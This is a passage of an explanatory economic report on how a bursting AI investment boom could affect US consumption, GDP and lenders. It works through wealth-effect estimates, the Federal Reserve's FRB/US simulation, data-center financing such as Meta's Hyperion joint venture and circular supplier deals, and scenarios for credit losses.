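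Still, the share of consumption in GDP is only a rough test of the stock market's wealth effect. Bigot and Espic list several things that should have reduced American consumer spending in 2025, including new tariffs, inflation and uncertainty about government policy. Perhaps a large wealth effect kept spending level when it would otherwise have fallen.

Baker's reply instead concerns how statisticians count housing. The national accounts count buying a home as investment, and they don't directly count mortgage payments, property taxes and insurance as consumption. They include an estimate of what owners would pay to rent their own homes. This makes little difference as long as house prices and rents rise together, but since the pandemic the cost of buying has risen about 20 percent more than the cost of renting.

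Owners may think of that extra cost as money spent, but it counts as saving in the accounts. The imputed rent on owner-occupied homes was $2,652 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 20 percent of it is $530 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP. Adding this to the $230 billion that a 1-cent effect explains gives $760 billion, or about 3.3 cents per dollar of the $23 trillion in extra wealth. The adjustment is therefore large enough to close the gap.

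It is probably too large. Millions of owners bought before prices rose and have fixed mortgage payments, and many others have no mortgage. Their taxes and insurance have gone up, but they are not paying 20 percent more for their homes. Baker calls the story speculative and says he would normally accept the standard categories.

Even if Baker is right about where the money went, his argument does not fully support his $720 billion figure. If stock market gains mostly went into bidding up houses, a crash would mostly bring house prices back down. Baker expects this and considers cheaper houses a good thing. Lower prices for existing houses would directly reduce GDP by almost nothing, because only the agents' fees on those sales count towards it. Spending would fall later as owners noticed that their homes had also lost value, but this effect is slower and less certain than the one in the original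 calculation.

Furman's figure also matters for a crash, because people who never raised their spending when their shares went up have no extra spending to cut. The exceptions are those who made plans based on their balances, such as a worker about to retire. The evidence is too recent to settle on one number, and anything from 1 to 3 cents is defensible.

### Who would cut back

If households bore the $24 trillion loss in proportion to the shares they own, the richest 10 percent would bear about 88 percent of it, an average of about $1.6 million per household. The other 90 percent would lose about $24,000 each on average. If households cut their annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, those in the richest 10 percent would spend about $47,000 less a year on average, and the rest about $720 less.

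Poorer families cut spending more for each dollar they lose, but they own too few shares for this to change the total much. The poorer half of US households own about 1 percent of shares, so their part of the loss would be $240 billion. Even at the Swedish figure of 23 cents per dollar lost, they would cut spending by only $55 billion.

The first businesses to suffer would therefore be those with wealthy customers, such as airlines, hotels, expensive restaurants and builders who renovate large houses. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Mark Zandi of Moody's considers this a weakness of the whole economy, because the richest fifth of households have been driving the growth in spending and their willingness to spend depends on share prices. Most of the waiters and cleaners at those businesses own no shares, but they would lose hours or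 jobs.

Households that sell shares to pay their bills, as many retirees do, would also soon have to spend less. Such households are becoming more common, according to JPMorganChase's *More U.S. households are supporting spending by drawing on investment wealth*.

### The Atlanta Fed's three scenarios

Mitra and Rapach published their study in September, before the market's record high. They combined data on household wealth, the portion held in shares and how strongly households adjust their spending when share prices change. From this they estimated how much total consumption, adjusted for inflation, responds to the stock market. They then applied the estimate to falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500, the same falls Furman later used for a burst bubble.

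They describe the resulting cuts in consumption as sizable by historical standards, with important consequences for the business cycle. The simple formula, at 2.7 cents and with a US market worth $80 trillion, implies that the three falls would lower consumption by about 2.4, 3.4 and 4.8 percent. In the recession that began at the end of 2007, consumption dropped by roughly 2 to 3 percent.

The comparison makes the scenarios look slightly worse than they are. The 2.4 percent is measured against what households would otherwise have spent, and spending normally grows. It grew 2.5 percent in the year to September 2026, according to Econbrowser. If the whole effect of a 25 percent fall arrived within a year, consumption would stop growing but not drop much. The method also assumes households will respond to share prices as they have in the past, so Furman's doubts about the years since the pandemic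 apply to it too.

### Why imported chips limit the damage

A crash would also lower capital spending. By the autumn of 2026, according to Furman, the United States was spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centers and the equipment inside them. A sudden stop would directly reduce GDP by less than that, because GDP measures only what a country produces itself. If Microsoft buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $100 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the total is the same whether Microsoft places the order or cancels it.

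Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports. The import share is close to 90 percent for computers and 80 percent for communications equipment, but only about 10 percent for construction. These figures imply that construction makes up roughly a fifth of the extra spending. If AI companies cut their spending by $100 billion, US output would directly fall by about $25 billion, with about two-thirds of that loss in construction. Electricians and construction firms near the data-center sites would lose most, along with the towns where they are based.

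The other $75 billion would have been spent on imports, so that loss would fall on other countries, especially Taiwan and South Korea.

Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall 10 percent in 2028, which looks mild by this measure. A 10 percent cut from $840 billion would be $84 billion, and it would reduce US production by about $21 billion, or 0.06 percent of GDP.

A builder who loses her job also spends less at local shops, so the final loss to the economy is larger than the initial one. Economists call the ratio of the final loss to the initial loss a multiplier. Chinn argues on Econbrowser that the end of the boom would have little net effect on GDP if a dollar of investment and a dollar of imports have similar multipliers, but that simply subtracting one from the other is misleading if their multipliers differ.

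### What the Federal Reserve's model predicts

To include such knock-on effects, Furman ran a simulation with FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff have used since 1996. Its 284 equations describe households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and about 60 of them are estimated from decades of data. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommended the exercise to readers who want to see how these parts of the economy affect one another.

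Furman first estimated how the economy would differ without the AI boom. He looked at data-center spending in excess of its 2015–2022 trend. This excess began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, with imported equipment accounting for about 1 percentage point. In the model, the remaining spending and its knock-on effects raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. With the rise in AI shares included, GDP was about 0.6 percent higher and the unemployment rate 0.3 points lower, which is roughly half a million fewer unemployed people.

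The model is roughly symmetric, so the end of the boom has about the same effect in reverse, but faster. If data-center spending returned to its trend and the gains on AI shares vanished, economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. Furman wrote that this was "nothing resembling a recession". The two years add up to slightly more than 0.6 percent, probably because the boom would have grown further before it ended.

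Several assumptions make the result this small:

- The Federal Reserve follows a fixed rule and adjusts interest rates to inflation and to how busy the economy is. Rates therefore rise during the boom and fall after it.
- People form expectations from past data. They do not panic because they suddenly foresee a slump.
- Three-quarters of the extra spending goes to imports. The trade data suggest an even higher share, which would make the effect smaller still.
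- AI itself has no effect on productivity in the simulation, so a crash cannot take any such gains away.

The interest-rate assumption matters because the boom has probably held back other parts of the economy. Investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, factory construction fell 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent. After a crash, lower rates and more available electricians could revive some of these projects. But AI is not the only reason for the decline, and cheaper loans alone will not revive construction in districts where offices are empty. Rate cuts after a crash would fit the Federal Reserve's past behavior. *The Economics of the Fed Put* finds that falls in share prices have predicted easier policy since the mid-1990s.

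Another reason Furman's result is so much milder than Baker's is that it assumes a smaller fall in share prices. If the seven companies on Furman's list had risen only as much as other shares since ChatGPT's launch, the US market would be worth $10 trillion less, a difference of about an eighth. Losing those extra gains would be a much smaller shock than the $24 trillion loss in Baker's example, where shares outside AI also fall. Furman calls FRB/US one model and "not the definitive truth".

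### When a fall would bring a recession

A recession is a broad decline in economic activity that lasts more than a few months, so one can occur even in a year when output grows. The US had a recession in 2001, although its GDP grew by about 1 percent that year. Annual growth below 1 percent is therefore a reasonable, if rough, warning sign of recession.

The table combines the two effects. It assumes that the economy would otherwise grow 2 percent, and that the end of the data-center boom takes a quarter of a percentage point off growth in the first year, about half of Furman's first-year effect. It also assumes that the stock market starts at $80 trillion, that households make two-thirds of their spending cuts in the first year, in line with Furman's simulation, and that each dollar of lost spending lowers GDP by a dollar.

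| Fall in the US market | Growth at 1 cent | Growth at 2 cents | Growth at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (the November 20 low) | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 30% (Baker) | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 35% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.6% |

At 3 cents, a fall of 25 percent would probably be enough for a recession. At 2 cents, the fall would have to be about 30 percent, and at 1 cent, even a 50 percent fall would only bring growth to the threshold. The fall up to November 20 was too small to cause a recession by itself, even if prices had stayed at that level, whether Furman or Baker is right.

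Baker's forecast that a recession would "almost certainly" follow also depends on how quickly households cut spending and how fast the economy was growing beforehand. In the table, his case leaves growth at 0.3 percent, which is weak enough for a recession but could instead mean a long period of very weak growth. If households made all their cuts in the first year, output would shrink by about 0.4 percent and his conclusion would be much stronger. But an economy that had been growing 3 percent could still grow more than 1 percent after a 30 percent fall in share prices, if households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost.

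Past crashes are a reason for some caution about predicting a recession from share prices alone. The S&P 500 lost about a third of its value in 1987 and about a quarter in 2022, and no recession followed either time. During the 2022 slide, Bloomberg used the 3-cent figure to estimate that five months of losses had removed about $300 billion of spending. Consumption still grew, because employers were hiring and many families had savings left from the pandemic that they would not have now.

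The table does not include the effects of the fear that a crash can cause. Chinn expects that the loss of wealth alone would not make GDP shrink, and calls this close to a consensus. But Chinn warns that a disorderly fall would raise uncertainty and so reduce demand further, and concludes, "So who knows." A company that cannot predict next year's sales has good reason to postpone hiring or building a factory, since waiting does little harm and a new factory is hard to undo. If such caution took another half point off growth, a 25 percent fall in share prices would push growth below 1 percent even with a wealth effect of 1 cent.

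## Who has lent money for AI and who would bear the defaults

The growth estimates above assume that AI companies keep paying their debts. If some default, their lenders will lose money too, and lenders can pass on losses in ways most shareholders cannot.

When AMD's shares fell 17 percent on November 5, its shareholders lost money, but most of them did not pass the loss on to anyone else. A lender's losses can spread because lenders usually owe money themselves. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans, using $90 from depositors and other creditors and $10 of its own capital. Its leverage (assets divided by capital) is 10. If borrowers fail to repay $4, this credit loss reduces the bank's capital to $6 and raises its leverage to 16. To get back to 10, it has to raise new capital or shrink its loans to $60, and many of the customers it turns away will have no connection to AI. If it loses more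 than $10, it cannot repay all its own creditors.

If an investment fund instead made the same $100 of loans with $50 of borrowed money and $50 from its investors, its leverage would be 2, and a $4 loss would barely change that. The harm a default does to others therefore depends on who made the loan as well as its size.

Shareholders who bought their shares with borrowed money can also pass losses on to their lenders. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an article from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that investors have been borrowing to buy AI stocks.

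### From cash to borrowing

In 2024 the five biggest AI spenders put about half of the cash their businesses generated into capital spending. Over the latest four quarters that share rose to 95 percent, according to Furman's *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026). New borrowing paid for about 9 percent of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

The companies' cash still just about covers their capital spending, but they borrow heavily because they also pay dividends, buy back shares and invest in AI developers. A company that generates $100, spends $95 on data centers and borrows $32 has $37 left for those other purposes. The five rely on debt to different degrees. Oracle is borrowing heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, while Microsoft can pay for much more of its construction itself.

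The Federal Reserve first examined this borrowing closely in its Financial Stability Report of November 13. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for "advanced computing" in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of the investment-grade bonds that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Apollo's figure of nearly half probably reflects a broader definition of AI-related borrowers. The Federal Reserve's data end on October 28, before the worst of the sell-off.

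The Federal Reserve put the outstanding public debt for advanced computing, mostly bonds, at more than $1.1 trillion. Much of this debt must be less than a year old, and few of the borrowers have yet had to repay or refinance it in a bad market. The Fed's figure excludes private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks or public bond markets, and nobody has a reliable total for those loans.

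The largest borrowers are also the safest. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together have about $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. Redwood expects the hyperscalers to spend roughly that much on construction and equipment in 2026, mostly from their own cash. If they stopped building, they could repay their debts within a year or two. Their suppliers, landlords and smaller competitors could not do the same, because many borrowed on the assumption that the building would continue.

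### How Meta financed Hyperion

A rich company can get a data center built without borrowing the money itself, as Meta is doing with Hyperion, a project in Louisiana that costs about $27 billion. Instead of selling its own bonds, Meta set up a joint venture in October 2025 with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specializes in private credit. Funds run by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns the rest.

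Almost all the money for construction came from bonds, which run until 2049. They had an A+ rating, well inside the investment-grade range, and yielded 6.58 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The bond manager Pimco reportedly bought about two-thirds of them for its clients, who include ordinary savers in bond funds.

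Once the campus is ready, Meta will rent all of it, and the venture will use the rent to pay the bondholders. The first lease lasts only four years, after which Meta can renew or leave. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) explains that technology companies like short leases because AI hardware wears out or becomes obsolete in four to six years. The companies cannot be sure how much space they will want after that. However, investors would be reluctant to buy a bond that runs for more than two decades if the only tenant could leave after four years.

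Meta solved this problem with a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the venture the difference, up to about $28 billion. For example, suppose Meta leaves after eight years, when the venture still owes $24 billion, and the empty AI data center in rural Louisiana sells for $9 billion. If the agreed amount matches the debt, Meta pays $15 billion and the bondholders get all their money back.

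| What happens | Who loses |
|---|---|
| Meta stays, but has too few customers for its AI | Meta's shareholders, who pay rent for a building they barely need |
| Meta leaves in the first 16 years | Mainly Meta's shareholders, through the guarantee |
| Meta leaves later, and the campus is worth less than the remaining debt | The venture's owners first, then the bondholders |
| Meta goes bankrupt | The venture's owners first, then the bondholders, who compete with Meta's other creditors |

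For the first two decades, then, the bondholders are relying mostly on Meta's ability to pay. They still demanded a yield 2¼ percentage points above that of Treasuries, according to Furman, who cites Bulletin 140 of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. On $27 billion, that premium costs about $600 million a year. It was roughly twice the premium on Meta's own long-term bonds at the time, so investors evidently saw some extra risk in a guarantee with conditions and a limit.

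Meta got flexibility and fewer liabilities on its balance sheet in return for the higher price. Under US accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when it starts using the building, and a guarantee only when it thinks it will probably have to pay. Meta considers payment on Hyperion improbable and has recorded no liability. Hyperion is therefore an off-balance-sheet commitment, an obligation that does not appear as debt in the company's accounts. Meta discloses the guarantee in the notes to its accounts, but someone who compares only companies' headline debt will miss it.

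Many data centers now depend on similar arrangements. At the end of 2025, the five largest US hyperscalers had signed $662 billion of data-center leases that had not yet started, according to a count by the rating agency Moody's cited by Shaping Tomorrow. That was 13 percent more than their total debt as Moody's measures it. Developers borrow against the rent promised in such leases. The European Central Bank (ECB) expects that if AI earnings disappoint, these debts will gradually move onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets and their credit ratings will suffer. Even if AI succeeds, each lease will go onto the hyperscaler's balance sheet once the building opens.

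### Suppliers that fund their customers

Meta, the tenant at Hyperion, backs the debt for that site. At a campus SB Energy plans to develop in Ohio, the tenant is OpenAI, which has far less cash than Meta, so the backing comes from the chip supplier, Nvidia. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed on August 17 to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases start and shrinks over 20 years. Makers of AI chips also guarantee the resale value of chips that customers put up as collateral, which makes lenders more willing to finance the purchase.

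These guarantees are a form of circular financing, in which a supplier helps fund its own customer. According to the IMF's count of the largest cases, reported by Vamvakidis and Wu, 14 such deals since 2023 combined about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The funding comes to 68 cents for each dollar of promised sales. Even if all of it went to the suppliers, the customers would still have to find $450 billion elsewhere, plus the money for salaries and electricity.

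When a smaller AI company fails, only its own investors should in principle lose money, as Tom's Hardware notes in *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. Circular deals spread the losses further. Suppose a chipmaker owns a $10 billion stake in an AI developer, and the developer has ordered $20 billion of the chipmaker's chips and borrowed $15 billion against chips it already has. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both the stake and the orders. The lenders take the chips and try to sell them, probably while other failing companies are selling theirs. Falling chip prices then reduce the value of the collateral behind loans to companies that are still paying. In *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, Stan (2026) reports that Wu called the combined effect a "triple whammy".

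A supplier's guarantee is also weak because the supplier may have to pay just when its own sales are falling. Nvidia could almost certainly pay $105 billion in a year like 2026. But if OpenAI stopped paying rent, it would probably be because demand for AI was lower than expected, and Nvidia would be losing orders from many other customers too.

Circular deals also make it harder for lenders to judge a borrower. They inflate sales, and they can inflate profits too, because Amazon and Alphabet report gains when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value. A lender who sees strong sales and profits at both companies in a deal may be counting the same investors' money twice.

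Lenders have some protection because shareholders, who put in a little under a third of the funding in the 14 deals, lose first. If all the deals were one company and all the money had gone into assets, those assets could lose almost a third of their value before lenders lost anything. But in some deals shareholders put in a much smaller share, and money that a developer has already spent on training a model protects lenders only if the model earns it back.

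### Who holds the loans

The Federal Reserve estimates that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), this covers the banks' dealings with large technology firms, data-center developers, private credit funds, utilities and special-purpose entities, which are companies set up to own a single project. Much of it is therefore exposure to companies such as Microsoft, which would survive almost any AI bust.

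A bank's exposure also includes money it has promised but not yet lent. In late 2025, large banks had promised about $450 billion in business loans to companies in or near the AI industry, but those companies had drawn only about $150 billion, according to the Chicago Fed. Estimates of bank lending vary widely for this reason. Shaping Tomorrow cites a figure of about $220 billion in direct credit lines, drawn and undrawn, from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide.

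What a bank should expect to lose is much smaller than its exposure:

expected loss = amount owed at default × chance of default × share not recovered

If a data-center developer has drawn $100 million of a $300 million credit line and has a 5 percent chance of defaulting, and the bank would recover 60 cents on the dollar, the expected loss is $2 million. The bank's exposure, counting the unused credit, is $300 million. Companies in trouble tend to draw whatever credit they have left before they fail. If this one draws the full $300 million first, the expected loss triples to $6 million.

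Adding up such expected losses works well only if the borrowers default for unrelated reasons. A bank with 100 loans to unrelated companies, each with a 5 percent chance of default, can expect about five to default. If all 100 companies depend on AI spending, the bank may have no defaults for years and then 30 at once, and its average loss is of little use in judging whether it would survive that.

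Investors outside the banks hold the riskier debt. They include life insurers; high-yield bond funds, which lend to companies with weak credit ratings; and business development companies (BDCs), which raise money from the public and lend mainly to smaller private companies. According to Furman, large BDCs such as Ares Capital have about one dollar of debt for each dollar from their shareholders. If a BDC's loans lost 20 percent of their value, its shareholders would lose about 40 percent, but its lenders would still get their money back.

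Those lenders are often banks, so a bank can have a stake in a data center without ever having dealt with its developer. The BDC's shareholders take losses before the bank does, and they were already nervous before the November crash. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), which summarizes the Federal Reserve's report, BDC share prices had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. These limits spare a fund from selling its loans cheaply, but they keep investors from getting at their money, and a fund that is losing cash makes few new loans.

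Life insurers have promised payments to retirees and to the families of people who die. An insurer's shareholders bear the first losses, and policyholders are at risk only if the insurer fails. Because their customers rarely all want their money at once, insurers can hold on to a bond whose price has fallen more easily than most investors can, but they still lose money if the borrower defaults.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that euro-area banks have little direct exposure to AI but strong links with funds and insurers that have more. When the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit, direct losses were limited, but insurers and pension funds faced larger losses as the prices of other assets fell, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, worries that outsiders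 know little about these connections. In a sell-off, investors who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans may pull their money out of all of them.

### Why the large totals cannot be added together

Commentators on AI debt have several very large numbers to choose from. The two largest are counts of off-balance-sheet commitments at big technology companies.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
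|---|---|---|
| over $680 billion | debt issued in 2026, up to October | Federal Reserve |
| over $1.1 trillion | public debt outstanding in October 2026 | Federal Reserve |
| close to $1 trillion | exposure of the largest US banks | Federal Reserve |
| $1.4 trillion | revenue promised in 14 circular deals since 2023 | IMF |
| over $3 trillion | off-balance-sheet commitments of seven companies, mid-2026 | Federal Reserve |
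| over $4 trillion | off-balance-sheet commitments of eight companies, mid-2026 | ECB |

Together these come to more than $11 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole buildout to cost $10.3 trillion through 2032, and most of that is still unspent, so the sum must count the same money several times.

Suppose, for example, that a developer spends $10 billion on a data center for Microsoft. The developer puts in $2 billion of its own money, sells $5 billion of bonds, and borrows $2 billion from a private credit fund and $1 billion from a bank. The credit fund got half of its $2 billion from the same bank. Microsoft signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year.

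The bonds add $5 billion to the debt issued that year and $5 billion to the debt outstanding. The bank has $2 billion of exposure, half of it through the credit fund. Microsoft has $15 billion of off-balance-sheet commitments until the building opens. These figures add up to $27 billion, but the building cost $10 billion, and lenders as a group can lose at most $8 billion plus unpaid interest.

The lease is the largest item partly because neither central bank discounts future payments, so a payment due in 2041 counts as much as one due next month. At an interest rate of 6 percent, 15 yearly payments of $1 billion are worth about $9.7 billion today, roughly a third less than the $15 billion the central banks would count. The Federal Reserve warns that its figure is not directly comparable with ordinary debt.

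The ECB's total is higher than the Federal Reserve's partly because it includes Anthropic, which has promised to buy a great deal of computing power from the other companies on the list. The two central banks also use different methods. Their totals largely cover the same contracts, so adding them together would count most of those contracts twice.

Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the Federal Reserve's figure from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. That total includes $1.14 trillion in leases that had not started and $1.93 trillion in purchase contracts. Guarantees for other companies, the part that most resembles lending, came to $115 billion, or about 4 percent. Including Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came too late for that count, would raise the share to about 7 percent. The purchase contracts include $707 billion at Alphabet for supplies, energy and content, some of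 which may have little to do with AI.

Most of the $3 trillion is therefore money that the companies have promised to pay for things they expect to use. If Nvidia has ordered $10 billion of memory chips and demand collapses, it might resell them for $4 billion and lose $6 billion. It would lose the full $10 billion only if the chips became worthless.

These commitments also protect many lenders. A developer's creditors are much safer if Microsoft has to pay rent for 15 years than if it can leave after four. The more firmly the hyperscalers are bound, the more of any loss will fall on their shareholders, who can absorb it without owing anyone else money. The Federal Reserve similarly writes that the largest technology firms may absorb losses in a downturn. Large binding leases at rich companies are therefore fairly good news for someone worried about banks. Debts are more worrying when the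 borrower's tenants can leave or may run out of money.

### What lenders charge

Bond yields and the price of default insurance distinguish strong borrowers from weak ones much better than total debt does. The neocloud CoreWeave issued unsecured bonds with an interest rate of 9.6 percent. By late November they yielded about 15 percent, according to Furman. Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 12 percent of the insured debt a year, close to its November 5 record. For Oracle, it cost about 3 percent, roughly four times as much as a year earlier.

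Such prices give a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is:

yearly cost of insurance ≈ chance of default that year × share of the debt lost

Assuming creditors would lose 60 cents on the dollar, a cost of 12 percent implies a 20 percent chance that CoreWeave defaults in a given year, or about two in three over five years. For Oracle, the same calculation gives 5 percent a year and a little under one in four over five years.

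The true chances of default are probably lower. Sellers of this insurance charge more than the losses they expect, because defaults are likely to come in a bad market and they want to be compensated for that risk. If half of CoreWeave's 12 percent is such compensation, the chance of default falls to 10 percent a year and about 40 percent over five years. CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders might also lose more than assumed, perhaps 80 cents on the dollar, because they come after lenders who have a claim on its chips. With a larger loss per default, the same insurance price would imply fewer defaults.

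The bondholders have lost money even though CoreWeave has not defaulted. A bond that pays 9.6 percent and has five years left yields 15 percent when its price falls to about 82 cents on the dollar. A fund that bought it at full price and sells now loses about 18 percent. A fund that keeps it until it matures gets everything back if CoreWeave pays, so its loss is only on paper. But a fund that has borrowed against the bond or faces withdrawals may have to sell before then.

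Furman finds high interest rates reassuring because lenders who demand 15 percent know they may not get their money back. That is true of investors who buy the bonds now, but the original buyers accepted 9.6 percent and get none of the extra compensation. High yields also make the borrower more likely to get into financial trouble. If CoreWeave replaced $10 billion of old debt at 15 percent, it would pay $1.5 billion in interest a year instead of $960 million, and that money has to come from customers who may themselves depend on new funding.

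Oracle's 3 percent is in some ways more worrying than CoreWeave's far higher price, because Oracle is a much larger company with an investment-grade rating, and cautious investors such as insurers and pension funds commonly own its bonds. If a rating agency cut Oracle to high-yield status, some of these investors would have to sell because of their own rules. Oracle's ability to repay depends heavily on OpenAI, whose revenue growth had reportedly stalled. The ECB also found that the premiums on hyperscalers' bonds had widened relative to those on other corporate bonds, which suggests that investors trust these companies' credit ratings somewhat less than before.

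## The $200 billion scenario and other estimates of lenders' losses

A few forecasters have estimated that lenders would lose between about $125 billion and $200 billion in total if many AI companies defaulted in the same bust. That is around a hundredth of what shareholders would lose.

### The Financial Times figure

It is unclear how the Financial Times arrived at $200 billion, or whether the figure consists of credit losses. The scenario's date, author and trigger are unconfirmed, as is the period the losses cover. No other outlet appears to have described the scenario in detail.

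That uncertainty matters because a $200 billion loss could come from very different events. It could be a fall in bond prices like the one at CoreWeave, but across all $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing. If the price of that debt fell 7 percent for each percentage point that yields rose, as is typical of bonds with eight or nine years left, a rise of 2.6 points would cost holders about $200 billion even without any defaults, though unlike a credit loss, that loss need not be permanent.

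Schmedders (2026) argues in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that such markdowns could hit several investments at once if one large customer merely cut its spending plans. The rating agency S&P, for example, gave negative outlooks to Meta and to two ventures, one financing the Hyperion campus and the other a campus in El Paso.

The Financial Times figure is also close to the top of a range that the consultancy TS Lombard published in October. Nothing confirms that either estimate came from the other.

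### TS Lombard's scenario for 2028

Dario Perkins of TS Lombard published the scenario on October 22, two weeks before the crash of November 5. It assumes that the AI boom ends in early 2028, according to Wallstreetcn. Perkins thinks slower growth in spending would be enough to cause trouble, even if spending did not fall. Unprofitable AI developers have promised billions in rent, and data-center operators have borrowed against those promises. The developers can pay only as long as investors keep giving them new money. Perkins compares this to the boom in subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. That boom collapsed once house prices stopped rising quickly.

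Perkins lists six possible triggers, including a large shortfall in AI revenue, a loss of access to credit, and a glut of chips after the current shortage. Regulators could also step in after a serious accident, and stock market listings could reveal that AI developers' finances are weaker than investors thought. On revenue, Perkins points out that about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales come from 1 percent of their customers, many of them loss-making start-ups that themselves depend on investors' money.

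The remaining trigger is an accounting effect. A company records no depreciation, the yearly loss in its equipment's value, on a data center that is still under construction. A developer that has leased the building doesn't count the rent as an expense until it opens either. If many sites open in the same year, both companies' reported profits could get much worse within 12 months, even if they have the customers they expected.

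| | Perkins's scenario |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | down 30% |
| Technology shares | down 40% |
| Other shares | down about 20% |
| Market value lost | about $20 trillion |
| Credit losses, 2028–2030 | $125 billion to $190 billion |
| US GDP | about 2 percentage points lower |
| Data-center construction jobs lost | about 800,000 |
| Unemployment rate | up about 0.5 points from those job losses |

The figures for shares are roughly consistent. Perkins puts technology at 40 percent of the US market, so the two falls would reduce the market's total value by 28 percent.

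Perkins's estimate of the GDP loss is more than three times what Furman's simulation implies, mainly because Perkins assumes a bigger boom. Furman started from data-center spending that was 1.3 percent of GDP above its trend in the third quarter of 2026. Perkins expects technology investment in early 2028 to be about 3 points of GDP higher than in 2023, and assumes that all of the increase disappears. If three-quarters of that spending goes to imports, the direct loss is about 0.75 points. If shareholders lost $20 trillion and cut their yearly spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, GDP would fall by another 1.2 points, for a total of almost 2. With Furman's assumption of 1 cent, the total would be closer to 1.3. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* has nearly the same estimate as Perkins, according to Wallstreetcn.

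Perkins still expects only a mild recession, like those of 1990 and 2001. Private-sector debt has grown much less than it did before 2008, and the Federal Reserve has plenty of room to cut interest rates. Cheaper loans would help home buyers and poorer households, whom high rates have squeezed for years. Perkins's main worry about this forecast is that companies might respond to the slump by automating faster, which would slow the return of jobs.

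### From defaults to a range of losses

The formula for a single loan also works for all the loans in a scenario:

credit loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share not recovered

Perkins expects AI-related debt to reach about $2.9 trillion by the end of 2027. AI companies other than the hyperscalers would owe about $545 billion to bondholders, $920 billion to banks and $650 billion to private credit funds, or $2.1 trillion in all. The rest is presumably the hyperscalers' own debt.

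Perkins treats $725 billion, about a quarter of the $2.9 trillion, as at risk. Borrowers default on 35 percent of that, or $254 billion, between 2028 and 2030. Lenders would lose $127 billion if they recovered half of the defaulted debt and $190 billion if they recovered only a quarter. Those losses would be between 4 and 7 percent of everything lenders had lent for AI.

This range is narrow because only the recovery rate varies. If 20 percent of the at-risk debt defaulted and lenders got back 60 cents on the dollar, they would lose $58 billion. If half of it defaulted and they got back 20 cents, they would lose $290 billion. High default rates and low recovery rates also tend to occur together, because a wave of defaults would depress the price of seized chips.

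Recoveries could be lower still if borrowers have pledged the same chips to more than one lender, a danger the BIS raised in June, according to Fortune (2026). If two lenders have each lent $5 billion against the same $5 billion of chips, they can recover at most half of their combined $10 billion by selling the chips.

The $725 billion of at-risk debt is probably the least certain input. Perkins considers neoclouds, Oracle, independent AI developers, and construction and equipment suppliers the most vulnerable, and together they could easily owe more than that. The $725 billion is only about a third of what companies other than the hyperscalers would owe. If half of those companies' debt were at risk, the same default and recovery rates would produce losses of $185 billion to $278 billion.

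On the other hand, much of the $2.1 trillion depends on rent from very rich tenants. Van Nieuwerburgh, cited by Schmedders, calculates that Hyperion has only $1.12 of cash available for each dollar due to its bondholders. The venture would be unable to pay them in full if that cash dropped by more than about 11 percent. This is unlikely while Meta is the tenant. A loan for a building with the same margin but a start-up as its tenant would be much riskier.

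The date of the bust matters too, because AI companies keep borrowing. Perkins expects them to issue about $700 billion of new bonds in 2027. If the boom lasted a year longer and total debt reached $3.6 trillion, the same assumptions would give losses of $158 billion to $236 billion.

Many combinations of inputs produce a loss of about $200 billion. In the simplest, borrowers default on 40 percent of $1 trillion in loans, and lenders recover half of the defaulted amount. The first row of the table uses Perkins's at-risk debt and lower recovery rate, with slightly more defaults. The last row uses all the AI debt that Perkins expects.

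| Amount lent | Share that defaults | Share not recovered | Credit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $725 billion | 37% | 75% | $201 billion |
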